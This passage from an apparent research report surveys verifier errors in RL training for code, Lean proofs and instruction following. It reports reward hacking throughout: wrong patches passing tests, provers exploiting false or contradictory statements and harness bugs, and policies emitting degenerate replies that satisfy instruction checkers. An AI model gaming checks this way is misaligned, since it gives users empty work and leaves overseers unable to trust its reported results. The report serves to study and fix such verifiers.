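OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder collection, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing the benchmark's 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of them are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, confirmed faults in 200 of those (27.4% of the public tasks). A separate review by engineers, five for each task, confirmed faults in 249 (34.1%).

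"Broken" here covers errors in both directions. Some tests were too strict, and some prompts omitted requirements or pointed to the wrong behavior. Other tests covered too little, so incomplete fixes could pass. The engineers chose low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the reviewing agents did so in only 4.1%. The best model had already passed 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the ones it passed must make up at least a tenth of the benchmark.

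According to Rajan, the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours on a second version, repairing or retiring 480 of the 731 tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 could still pass the tests for 23 of 100 sampled tasks with a wrong patch.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) suggests that tests reject good patches less often than OpenAI's figures might imply. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, asked project maintainers to review 31 patches that had failed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The patches covered 27 issues, and the maintainers found a wrongly rejected patch for only one of them. The two results are compatible because OpenAI searched the most suspicious tasks for tests that could reject a correct solution, while METR looked at patches that models had written, many of which were probably wrong. A maintainer might also reject a working patch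 for its style, which would hide an error by the tests.

### What a maintainer checks

A project's maintainers may reject a patch even if it works. METR had four maintainers from three of SWE-bench Verified's repositories review 265 AI-written patches that had passed the tests, along with human patches that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch into the project's main code, without knowing who or what had written it. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so even a good patch has a substantial chance of rejection.

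METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. After the adjustment, maintainers would still have refused roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. On average, models scored about 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than under the tests.

Maintainers rejected many patches for poor quality, such as verbose code or a failure to follow the project's conventions. But they also found patches that broke other code or did not solve the issue, and these are false positives even if "correct" means only that the program works.

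The study probably overstates the practical gap in one respect, because the models had a single attempt, whereas human developers usually revise a patch after review comments. It was lenient in another respect, because maintainers overlooked missing tests they would normally require. Its newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may have changed since then.

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has tried to turn maintainers' standards into a checker. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes its benchmark of 150 tasks, which maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote for their own code. Some of each task's criteria are blockers, which a maintainer would insist on before merging, and a patch that misses any of them scores zero. The other criteria affect the score but cannot cause a rejection by themselves.

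One task is to add a function called `LOG_WARNING`, which prints warnings, to a C++ project and use it throughout. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but sent the remaining lines directly to the error output. The user would see the same message as if every line had used `LOG_WARNING`, so the patch would pass a test of the output. It fails the maintainers' criteria because, if a developer later changed where `LOG_WARNING` sends its messages, only the first line would go to the new place.

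FrontierCode uses ordinary tests where it can and adds other kinds of checks. Programs apply the project's formatting rules and check whether a patch changes more files than it should. Tests that the model writes must fail on the original code, since a test that passes there would not detect the bug. A model judge reviews qualities such as readability. To avoid the `get_annotation` problem, another language model can adapt the reference tests to the names used in the submitted patch. Before using the criteria for a task, its developers try them on a deliberately incomplete solution and a valid alternative one, to find both false positives and false negatives. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer errors than on SWE-bench Pro, but they apply that figure to false positives in one place and to all misclassifications in another.

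Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) raised the number of blocking criteria by 43% and added more criteria for thoroughness, which cover requirements that the prompt doesn't state but a developer could infer from the code. For example, if a bug occurs in two similar parts of a program and the prompt mentions only one, the patch should fix both. Cognition also checked the reference solutions more closely. In 80% of the tasks, the final reference differs from the change the project originally merged.

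At launch in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 45.5%. Anthropic reported 49.1% for its newer Claude Fable 5.2 in November. By contrast, Kadam cites a top score of 97% on SWE-bench Verified in September. The difference partly reflects harder tasks, so it does not show how many working patches a maintainer would refuse. The scores also give partial credit for quality, so if some patches clear every blocker but miss other criteria, the share that clear every blocker is higher than the score.

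Stricter criteria may separate models that score similarly on ordinary tests. The eight models that Cognition compared scored within 11 points of one another on the previous version of FrontierCode but were spread over 28 points on the new one. Larger tasks may account for some of that spread.

Such criteria take a long time to write. Maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task. At that rate, a training set the size of Chambon and colleagues', which has 2,723 problems, would take over 100,000 hours of expert work.

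Ordinary tests also often leave out security. Kadam reports that on SusVibes, a benchmark built from real repositories, leading agents wrote code that worked but was insecure on about four in ten tasks. Adding an automatic quality score to the reward does not necessarily help. Kadam found that models trained on a single such score often learned to score well without improving the code, and some wrote trivial programs.

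Speed is easier to measure, but rewarding it also took care. Chambon and colleagues found that simply rewarding shorter running times barely helped. They then built larger test inputs, ran programs on isolated machines and compared each program with human solutions to the same problem. With these changes, the share of a 32-billion-parameter model's attempts that were both correct and at least as fast as the median human solution rose from 30.7% to 50.4%, with no loss of correctness.

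## What does a proof kernel certify, and what does it leave to people?

Unlike a test suite, a formal proof covers every case its theorem mentions, so a policy cannot earn the reward by being right on a few examples. However, the kernel checks the proof against a formal theorem, and people still have to make sure that the theorem matches the problem they meant.

### From tactics to a checked proof

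In Lean, the statement of a theorem is a type (a precise description of a kind of object), and a proof is an object of that type, called a proof term. For example, one proof term for the theorem "if A and B are true, then B and A are true" is a function that takes a pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B, and returns the two in the opposite order. The kernel works out the function's type and compares it with the statement. A function that returned the pair unchanged would have the type "if A and B are true, then A and B are true", so the kernel would reject it.

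People and models rarely write proof terms directly. They write commands called tactics, such as `simp`, which simplifies expressions, and `omega`, which proves many statements about whole numbers. A tactic may search or guess. According to Lean's reference manual, each tactic produces a term for the kernel to check, so bugs in tactics do not threaten the soundness of the system. The kernel checks a policy's proof the same way, however the policy arrived at it.

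### What an accepted proof depends on

The kernel accepts a proof relative to the axioms, definitions and hypotheses it receives. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Mathlib, the main library of mathematics for Lean, relies on three standard axioms, but a file can add others. If a file adds the theorem itself as an axiom, the policy can "prove" the theorem by citing that axiom. The keyword `sorry`, which marks an unfinished proof, has a similar effect.

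Some tactics also require users to trust more than the kernel. `native_decide` checks a statement by running compiled code, so its answer depends on Lean's whole compiler. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) notes that known bugs in this method have led to proofs of `False`, a statement that should be unprovable and from which every other statement follows.

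A formal theorem can assume much of the argument for its conclusion. In *The LeBrun–Salamon Conjecture Is True in Dimensions up to 56*, Daura Serrano, Gohr and colleagues (2026) partly formalized their geometric result in Lean. The formal theorem assumes up to 17 results from earlier papers. The kernel confirms that the conclusion follows from these results, but people have to check that they are true and that the Lean versions state them correctly.

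The harness has to enforce the remaining rules. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a typical set in *Benchmarking Agents for Proving Theorems in Quantum Algorithms and Quantum Information*. Their harness recompiles each submission in a fixed environment and accepts it only if the proof adds no axioms, contains no `sorry` and leaves everything outside the proof unchanged. Without the last rule, a policy could replace the theorem with an easier one.

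### Provers that learn from Lean

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof was an early success for this kind of reward. It combined a language model with the learning algorithm of AlphaZero, the company's program for chess and Go. Another model translated informal problems into millions of formal statements in Lean. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements and learned from the attempts that Lean verified. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems after people had translated the problems into Lean by hand.

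To prepare training data for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (2025), a large general model split difficult theorems into smaller steps, and a smaller prover proved the steps. The assembled proofs served as examples to imitate before reinforcement learning with GRPO. In that later stage, the policy made 32 attempts at each theorem, and the reward depended on whether Lean accepted the proof.

Lean's feedback can also guide a system as it works, without changing the model's weights. In *M2F*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that translates textbooks into Lean. It proposes a small edit to a proof, runs Lean, and keeps the edit only if the file then has fewer errors, or the same number of errors and fewer unfinished proofs. The agent proved 96% of the theorems in FATE-H, a benchmark that supplies the formal statements, compared with 80% for Seed-Prover 1.5, which ByteDance trained by reinforcement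 learning. M2F also translated 479 pages of mathematics into 153,853 lines of Lean in about three weeks.

### When the formal statement is wrong

Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtraction stops at zero and 2 − 3 = 0. Suppose a developer wants to use the identity a − b + b = a, which is true for all integers, but declares a and b as natural numbers. If a is 2 and b is 3, the left side is 0 + 3 = 3, not 2. The formal statement is false, so a sound kernel will reject every attempted proof, and the policy can't earn the reward or learn anything from the problem. The developer could repair the statement by declaring a and b as integers or by adding the hypothesis that b is at most a.

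A prover that can earn rewards for disproofs, as AlphaProof could, might still learn from the broken version, but it would learn about Lean's subtraction instead of the intended algebra.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues found this mistake in FormalMath, a collection of 5,560 Lean problems. One problem compares the set M of numbers a² + 1 with the set N of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. M contains 2, 5, 10 and so on. N contains the same numbers and also 1, so M lies strictly inside N. In Lean's natural numbers, however, b² − 4b is 0 when b is 1, 2 or 3, so N contains only 5, 10, 17 and so on. M still contains 2 but N does not, so the formal theorem is false.

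Truncated subtraction can also make a statement far too easy to prove. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately wrote a misleading version that replaced the exact equality with a truncated difference. The primes 3 and 3 then satisfy the statement for 20, because 6 − 20 is truncated to 0, and for every larger even number. Karazoupis tested the pair on 999,998 even targets, and it solved the original equation only for 6. All six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, because the statement it proved was true.

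When a theorem's hypotheses contradict each other, a policy can earn the reward without working on the conclusion. Suppose a theorem assumes that x is greater than 3 and less than 2. No number satisfies both conditions, and any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so the policy can prove the theorem by showing that the hypotheses conflict.

An early version of CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems, had a less obvious contradiction. One problem concerned an infinite repeating sequence whose shortest period is N. The formal statement expressed "shortest" by requiring that no natural number below N be a period. But zero is below N, and Lean counts it as a period of every sequence because shifting a sequence by zero places leaves it unchanged. No sequence could therefore meet the requirement. The maintainers have since corrected the statement.

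GRPO would reinforce the rollouts that found such a contradiction, so the policy would learn to look for contradictions instead of attempting the real problem.

Other formal statements leave out part of the problem. One Olympiad problem asks for a proof of an inequality and for the cases in which its two sides are equal. Some versions of miniF2F, a set of 488 competition problems, include only the inequality. A prover can then earn full reward for an incomplete solution. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also describe how Aristotle, a system from Harmonic, solved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős by proving a weaker version than he had intended. Nobody had noticed the error in the formal statement until the system found a trivial proof.

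### An audit of five benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for such faults on a larger scale by auditing miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. Including forks (modified copies) and subsets, the audit covered 13 versions and 10,318 statements. Their program searched for risky patterns and tried to prove that the risk could not arise. For a subtraction of natural numbers, a − b, it tried to prove that b is at most a. It reported a finding whenever it could not find a proof.

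The program reported 4,833 findings and mechanically certified 398 of them, for example by finding numbers that disprove a theorem. Dividing either figure by the number of statements would not give an error rate. Seven of the 13 versions are copies of miniF2F, two of which contain the same statements, so one fault can count several times. A single statement can also trigger several warnings. Many warnings are harmless because the statement rules out the risk in a way the program does not recognize. A language model that reviewed the ProverBench warnings removed 35% of them without losing any confirmed fault.

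Half of the certified faults, 199 of 398, are problems with axioms or unfinished proofs in ProverBench alone. The counts miss some faults because the program cannot check whether a well-formed statement means the same as the original problem.

Faulty statements can raise or lower a benchmark score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues chose 20 problems with certified faults, all unprovable as written, and corrected them by hand. Two provers had solved none of the originals. After the corrections, DeepSeek-Prover-V2's 7-billion-parameter model solved 3 and Kimina-Prover-8B solved 2. On ProofNet, where many faulty statements were too weak, correcting them lowered the provers' scores.

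The audit covered benchmarks, not training sets. But language models translated the problems for most such benchmarks, and developers also use language models to produce training statements. Training data therefore likely contains similar faults, which would change the rewards directly.

### Errors in the checking software

Sometimes a harness counts a proof that never reached the kernel. Because of a bug in older versions of Lean, the front end (the software that reads a file and prepares its contents for the kernel) could drop a theorem without reporting an error. A harness that looked only for error messages would then count the theorem as proved. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found at least three such cases among the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2. Lean's developers fixed the bug in version 4.20.

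Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that provers trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that raises their reward. Three proofs are weak evidence for such a general claim, and they do not show whether training had reinforced the trick. But if the harness used in training had the same flaw, these proofs would have counted as successes in GRPO.

The Lean community has since built comparator, a tool for checking proofs from untrusted sources. A trusted person writes a file stating the theorem, and the prover supplies another with the proof. Comparator checks that the proof establishes the same theorem, uses only permitted axioms and passes the kernel's check. According to its documentation, the result can be trusted only if the prover controls nothing but its own file, the sandbox works and the kernel is correct.

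In the summer of 2026, researchers found several bugs that broke the last condition. The table summarizes fixes from the release notes of Lean (2026). Nanoda and lean4lean are separately developed kernels that can recheck a proof.

| Date of the fix | Fault | Would another check have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| July 22 | A malicious program running in the same process could trick the kernel | Yes, comparator was unaffected |
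| July 28 | The kernel skipped a type check in certain nested definitions | Comparator would not, but an up-to-date nanoda would |
| August 21 | Whether the kernel treated two expressions as equal could depend on earlier comparisons | Yes, nanoda rejected the false proofs |
| August 21 | The kernel let certain ill-formed terms pass | Nanoda also accepted the false proof, but lean4lean probably would not |
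| August 21 | An overflowing counter could corrupt memory | Yes, nanoda does not use the affected software |

A supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers, revealed the bug fixed on July 28. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), reports that Ramana Kumar produced the proof with help from AI and that a week-old version of nanoda also accepted it. The two kernels had unrelated bugs, and the proof exploited both. Checking with an independent kernel makes it harder to construct a false proof that passes, but does not rule one out.

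AI models helped find many of these faults. Patrick Hulin used GPT-5.6 Sol to find the one fixed on July 22, and OpenAI's Daniel Selsam reported all three August bugs after using the company's internal models. According to Lean's September release notes, the August bugs require deliberately constructed input, so they matter mainly for proofs from untrusted sources. A policy in training should count as an untrusted source, because it is rewarded for anything the verifier accepts. However, people directed the models, so these discoveries do not show that a policy would find such a bug by itself during training.

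Faults outside the kernel can also produce a misleading verdict. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean's editor displaying check marks beside a nonsensical proof of the theorem. The security company traced the fault to a function that splits text.

Lean's developers responded by making it easier to recheck proofs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a command that checks a proof with the official kernel and four others. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under close human supervision and proved it consistent, assuming that the underlying set theory is consistent. The consistency proof rules out programming mistakes in con-leche's checking algorithm, but the compiler that builds it could still have bugs. To reduce that risk, the developers used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, which has a different compiler.

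### Who checks that a statement is faithful?

Checking the proof with more kernels would not have exposed the error in the Goldbach statement, because the proof was valid. Someone has to compare the formal statement with the original problem. This is less work than checking a proof, since the reader needs to understand only the statement and the definitions it uses. One careful reading can cover every rollout on that problem.

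Even so, people often check only a sample. Zhang and colleagues ran automated checks on all 76 of their benchmark's theorems, but researchers compared only selected high-risk statements with the source mathematics. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, about 45% of them with Lean code. It recommends several tests before anyone relies on AI-generated Lean code, and says nobody had yet applied them systematically to OpenAI's collection.

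Language models can do some of the comparison. In *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026) tried two methods on textbooks that AI agents had translated into Lean. In direct comparison, a model reads both statements and decides whether the Lean version implies the textbook's. In back-translation, one model turns the Lean statement into ordinary language without seeing the textbook, and another compares the result with the original.

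| Formalized material | Different from the source, by direct comparison | Different from the source, by back-translation |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical analysis (Meek and colleagues' own system) | 42% | 40% |
| Real and convex analysis (M2F) | 25% | 26% |
| Algebraic combinatorics (RepoProver) | 18% | 19% |

The totals are close, but the two methods agreed on only 73% to 78% of individual statements. Two of the researchers rechecked 20 of the direct judge's verdicts on their own system. They agreed with all 10 "acceptable" verdicts and 8 of the 10 "different" verdicts. If a fifth of all the judge's "different" verdicts are wrong, the 42% would fall to about 34%, though a sample of 20 is too small for a precise correction. The M2F figures are weaker evidence because, for nearly all of its statements, the judges could compare the Lean code only with M2F's own description, not with the original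 textbook.

The divergent statements show that a compiler doesn't check whether a formal theorem matches its source. One textbook theorem covers matrices of any size, but the agent proved seven separate theorems, for sizes 1 to 7. Lean accepted all seven, though together they prove less than the textbook theorem.

A model judge can also give too many false warnings. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on 92 problems, asking it to look for six kinds of mismatch. It found 91% of the labeled errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct, so a person would have had to dismiss about three false warnings for each correct one.

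*What Has Actually Been Proved?* (Venturim, Silva and colleagues, 2026) introduces LeanTrail, which checks separately whether Lean code states a paper's result and whether that result has been proved. For each result in a paper, LeanTrail retrieves up to 20 likely counterparts from the Lean code by comparing text and names. A model judges whether any of them states the same result. An ordinary program then traces the proof's dependencies to check whether it relies on an unfinished proof. The model isn't given the program's verdict, so its mistakes cannot cause an unfinished proof to be marked as finished.

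Venturim and colleagues tested LeanTrail on 98 items from three projects, using labels that two people had agreed on. It assigned the right status to 91.8% of items with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge and 92.5% with GPT-6 Sol. But half of the items appeared in neither the Lean code nor the accompanying written plan, and LeanTrail made at most one mistake per run in separating these from the rest. Only seven items were both faithful and fully proved.

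The two judges made different mistakes on the harder items. With Gemini, 17.9% of LeanTrail's reports that a result was fully formalized were wrong. With GPT-6 Sol, none were wrong, but LeanTrail identified only 52.4% of the fully formalized results, compared with 85.7% with Gemini. In one subtle mismatch, which Gemini caught, the paper required a single constant that works for every set and every size, but the Lean theorem allowed a different constant each time. Venturim and colleagues advise that a person confirm any favorable verdict before relying on it.

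Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that no program can correctly resolve every ambiguity in mathematical language. They present this as a mathematical result about the fully general problem, so a tool could still work well on most statements. They also show that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not follow the written proof that accompanied it. This mismatch matters to a reader who wants to know whether the written argument is sound. For a training reward, the Lean proof can take any route as long as the formal statement is faithful to the intended one.

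If developers used a judge like these to filter training problems, the kind of errors it made would matter more than its overall accuracy. Rejecting many good statements would do little harm if models could produce more, but accepting altered statements would put them in the training set, where the kernel would reward proofs of the wrong theorem.

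## What do format and instruction checkers teach?

Format and instruction checkers are the simplest verifiers in RLVR. A format checker tests only the structure of a response, and an instruction checker tests whether the response follows a rule in the prompt, such as including a required keyword. They don't use an answer key, test suite or theorem, and they don't check whether the response is right or useful.

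### Rewards for the shape of a response

An answer matcher can grade only an answer that it can find, so developers often add a small reward for presenting the answer properly. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives code that amounts to this:

```
reward = 0
if the response contains "Step" or "Therefore":
    reward = reward + 0.2
if the extractor finds a final answer:
    reward = reward + 0.3
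```

A correct answer earns another 1.0. The response "Therefore `\boxed{0}`" earns the full 0.5 on every problem, although it contains no reasoning and is nearly always wrong. A careful solution that ends with "so the total is 42" earns at most 0.2, even if 42 is correct, because the extractor looks for a box or a label such as "Answer:" and finds neither.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero's reward for using the thinking tags had the same weight as its accuracy reward. If each is worth 0 or 1, a wrong answer with the tags earns as much as a correct answer without them. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) describes a reward that avoids such ties. It gives 0.375 for closing the reasoning tag and 0.375 for writing anything after it, so the format bonus is at most 0.75, less than the 1.0 for a correct answer.

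Under GRPO, however, a smaller format bonus doesn't help when every answer in the group is wrong. Suppose two of eight wrong rollouts have the right format. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the bonus, so those two get an advantage of +1.73 whether the bonus is 0.75 or 0.01. A policy that can't yet solve its problems therefore learns only the format. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, says developers commonly complain that their format reward has reached 1.0 while accuracy remains at zero.

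Once every rollout has the right format, the format reward adds the same amount to each rollout's total. As *PrAg-PO* (2026) notes, a constant has no effect on GRPO's advantages, so the format reward stops influencing training. Some developers omit it altogether. The system in *InftyThink+* (2026), for example, reasons in rounds and has to parse each round's output before starting the next. A badly formatted output ends the attempt, so the policy already loses the task reward.

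DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for reasoning in a consistent language, because R1-Zero had mixed English and Chinese. The reward equaled the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language, such as English for an English problem. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, language consistency gradually declined without this reward and stayed stable with it. Math scores were about the same with the reward, but coding scores were slightly lower. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people find reasoning in one language easier to read.

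### Higher scores from the same answers

When Hugging Face regraded its leaderboard, it found that a benchmark's extractor can also miss correct answers. A model that learns to box its answers can therefore score higher without getting more of them right.

*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) measured this effect by grading the same outputs with different extractors. For one science question, Qwen2.5-7B ended its response with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." A version trained by RLVR on mathematics put the letter B in a box. Both were correct, but an extractor that reads only boxes counted only the second as correct. On 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, the gain from training was 30.6 points with that extractor and 9.8 points with Lyu's own, which also reads answers stated in the text.

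Even the lower figure depends on the extractor. With a third program, which extracted some of the original model's answers that Lyu's had missed, the gain was only 1.0 point. With a fourth, which looked for a line beginning with "Answer:", the result was a loss of 1.8 points.

Lyu then pooled results from four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models on three multiple-choice tests outside mathematics. The average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 with Lyu's, so 82% of the gain came from the format. When language models read a sample of the responses instead, the figure was 77%.

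These percentages do not apply to RLVR in general. For a 32-billion-parameter pair of models, format explained only about 2% of the gain, because the original model already boxed nearly every answer when asked. Format also explained almost none of the gain on ordinary math problems, where both versions of the smaller models used boxes. Lyu wrote the prompts and applied some extractors to tests that the extractors' developers do not use them for, so the 82% is not an estimate for published scores.

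A format requirement can also make one training method look better than another. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares models trained with different combinations of reward functions. On GSM8K, one model scored 58.5% and another 66.0% when the answer had to be between certain tags. When the extractor accepted a number elsewhere in the response, they scored 67.7% and 67.3%, so the earlier gap came from their use of the tags rather than their reasoning.

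### Instructions the training did not cover

Instruction checkers allow an unusually clear test of whether a model improves only on the types of instruction its checkers cover. Each type has its own rule, so researchers can count the types used in training and test the model on others.

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, the standard test. Its roughly 500 prompts cover 25 types of instruction, such as mentioning a keyword at least three times. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which had been rewarded for following just one format, scored 46.6% on IFEval. The full R1, which also learned from written examples and broader rewards, scored 83.3%.

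By 2025, some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80%. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, suspected that developers had trained their models too narrowly on the 25 types. They built IFBench, which has 58 new types, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. Leading models of the time, including Claude 4 Sonnet, scored below 50% on it.

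The team also wrote 29 instruction types for training, none of which appear in either test. They combined these with IFEval's 25 and used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. Its score rose from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval, whose types it had seen in training, and from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench, whose types were new to it. The IFBench score rose by more points but had more room to improve. Training removed 26% of the failures on IFBench, compared with 59% on IFEval.

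Learning therefore carried over to new rules, though less completely. The gain on unseen types also varied more with the training setup. In another run from the same starting model, the trained model scored 89.7 on IFEval but only 30.6 on IFBench.

Pyatkin and colleagues tried several ways of widening the training set:

- **More types.** They trained on all 29 new types plus 5 to 25 of IFEval's. IFEval scores were highest with all 25, but the number had less effect on IFBench. They conclude that more variety helps, although every run already included the 29 new types, so the experiment does not show how a policy with only a handful would do.
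- **More instructions per prompt.** Training with up to five or six instructions at once worked better than stopping at three, even though IFEval prompts have at most three and IFBench prompts at most two.
- **Wider ranges of numbers.** A policy trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than one trained on the same range as the test. A range that included the test values and extended beyond them worked as well as the same range, and often better.
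- **Missing categories.** Leaving out all the rules on length or keywords hurt IFEval scores most. Leaving out capitalization or format made little difference.

*VerIF* (2025) reports similar transfer from a smaller set of constraint types. Its training data covered five broad types, including length and keywords, and the policy improved on most of IFEval's types, with larger gains on those it had trained on.

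The unseen rules in IFBench are fairly close to the training rules. Pyatkin and colleagues designed the training types to teach basic skills such as counting and copying, which many IFBench rules also require. They also kept only instructions that a short Python function could check. IFBench therefore shows transfer from some countable properties of a text to others. A separate test is needed to check whether the policy still answers the request.

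### What the rules leave out

One prompt in Pyatkin and colleagues' data asks how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit. It also requires a response of at least 972 words, with at least five uses of "interview", several other keywords and some highlighted text. The trained policy repeated the keywords in bold over and over, without addressing the question about the shop.

The Tülu model also did worse on ordinary requests. Its score on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges the quality of general answers, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Its scores on math and general knowledge fell by only one or two points.

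Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, found the same pattern in released models. When asked for an explanation that included exactly five numbers, DeepSeek V4 Pro replied only "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which passes IFBench's check. Three model judges gave this reply an average of 2 out of 10 as an answer. They gave the model's response to the same request without the five-number rule an average of 9.33.

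Some rules may make a loss of quality unavoidable, since nobody can write a good recipe without repeating a word. To see whether training makes the loss worse, Yoon and colleagues trained five policies on Pyatkin and colleagues' data. Answer quality fell by an average of 1.26 points out of 10 even on prompts where a policy followed the rules both before and after training. The earlier answers show that the policies could follow those rules and write better answers.

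Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, recorded such a decline as they trained Qwen2.5-7B on the 29 new types from Pyatkin and colleagues. The median length of its answers on held-out prompts fell from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 steps and 18 after 390. When one prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution, with no word used more than four times, the policy answered "China" and earned the full reward.

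Each team tried adding something to the reward that depends on the content:

- Pyatkin and colleagues used a reward model. A response that followed the rules gained 1 point if the reward model scored it highly and lost 0.5 if not.
- Yoon and colleagues measured how probable the original policy would find the response if the prompt contained only the request. They gave a bonus when this probability fell between those of two responses from the original policy, one written with the rules and one without. A response above that range earned nothing, because simply rewarding high probability had led a policy to repeat phrases.
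- Goldstein and colleagues created new tasks, in which the policy drafts a document and a model judge checks whether it covers the required content.

| Policy and measure | Before training | Rules alone | With a reward for content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B (Pyatkin and colleagues): IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 | 30 |
| Tülu 3 8B: AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 | 21.3 | 31.6 |
| Average of five policies (Yoon and colleagues): IFBench | 27.0 | 44.9 | 34.6 |
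| Average of five policies: answer quality, out of 10 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (Goldstein and colleagues): IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |

In all three cases, preserving quality meant giving up more than half of the gain on IFBench. This suggests that much of the original gain came from neglecting the request, although the runs also differed in other ways. For instance, Goldstein and colleagues' tasks contained few rules like those in IFBench, which alone could explain the small gain in their last column.

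AdvancedIF, in the bottom row, uses criteria written by experts and is closer to what users ask for. Training on rules alone raised Qwen2.5-7B's IFBench score by 16 points but lowered its AdvancedIF score by almost 2 points. Yoon and colleagues tested their five policies on AdvancedIF and two similar benchmarks, making 45 comparisons with the original models. Policies trained on rules alone improved in 14 of the 45, and those trained with the added bonus improved in 40.

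A judge can prevent the worst answers without being very accurate. Goldstein and colleagues' judge accepted 45 of the 78 responses that people had marked as failing. The policy trained with it still wrote full-length documents, with a median of at least 389 words throughout training. Apparently, the policy could not exploit the judge's errors with one-word answers.

Developers now often combine programs and judges as verifiers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training with both and reports a gain of 24.7% on IFBench. People still choose the starting rules. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a recipe in which a language model combines instructions from a manually written pool into prompts with two to six rules each. Most such rules are for English text, as *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) points out, so a policy gets little practice with instructions that depend on features of other languages.

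Scores on newer tests depend just as much on whether training covered the criteria being tested. Goldstein and colleagues tested 17 models on their LIFT-Bench benchmark, which checks both rules and content. Kimi K3 had the highest overall score, 0.90, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.84. Training on tasks from the benchmark's own generator raised Qwen2.5-7B's average across the ten parts from 0.42 to 0.82, close to the 0.83 of Claude Fable 5, a far more capable model. The same training raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by less than one point on AdvancedIF, whose criteria it did not cover.

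## How much random error can training bear?

Most of the errors described so far have a specific cause, such as an answer format that the checker can't parse. Researchers studying how errors affect training often start with a simpler case, in which each verdict has a fixed chance of being wrong. This case has a mathematical theory, and several teams have tested it by flipping verdicts on purpose.

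### From error rates to J

Suppose a checker accepts wrong responses at rate p and rejects correct ones at rate q. A wrong response earns a reward of 1 with probability p, so its expected reward is p. The expected reward of a correct response is 1 − q. If the true reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, a single formula covers both:

expected reward = p + (1 − p − q) × true reward

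GRPO then subtracts the group mean. Every rollout's expected reward contains the same p, so the subtraction removes it:

expected reward − expected group mean = (1 − p − q) × (true reward − true group mean)

The factor 1 − p − q is J. It is the fraction of the true signal that survives the checker's errors, on average.

If p = 0.1 and q = 0.3, then J = 0.6. In a group with two correct rollouts out of eight, a perfect checker gives each correct rollout an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, before any division by the standard deviation. With the noisy checker, the expected reward is 0.7 for a correct rollout and 0.1 for a wrong one, and the expected group mean is 0.25. The expected advantages are therefore +0.45 and −0.15, which are 0.6 times the original values.

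Real checkers vary widely on this measure. Math-Verify's J was about 0.93 on the DeepScaleR math problems but at most 0.47 on the science collection.

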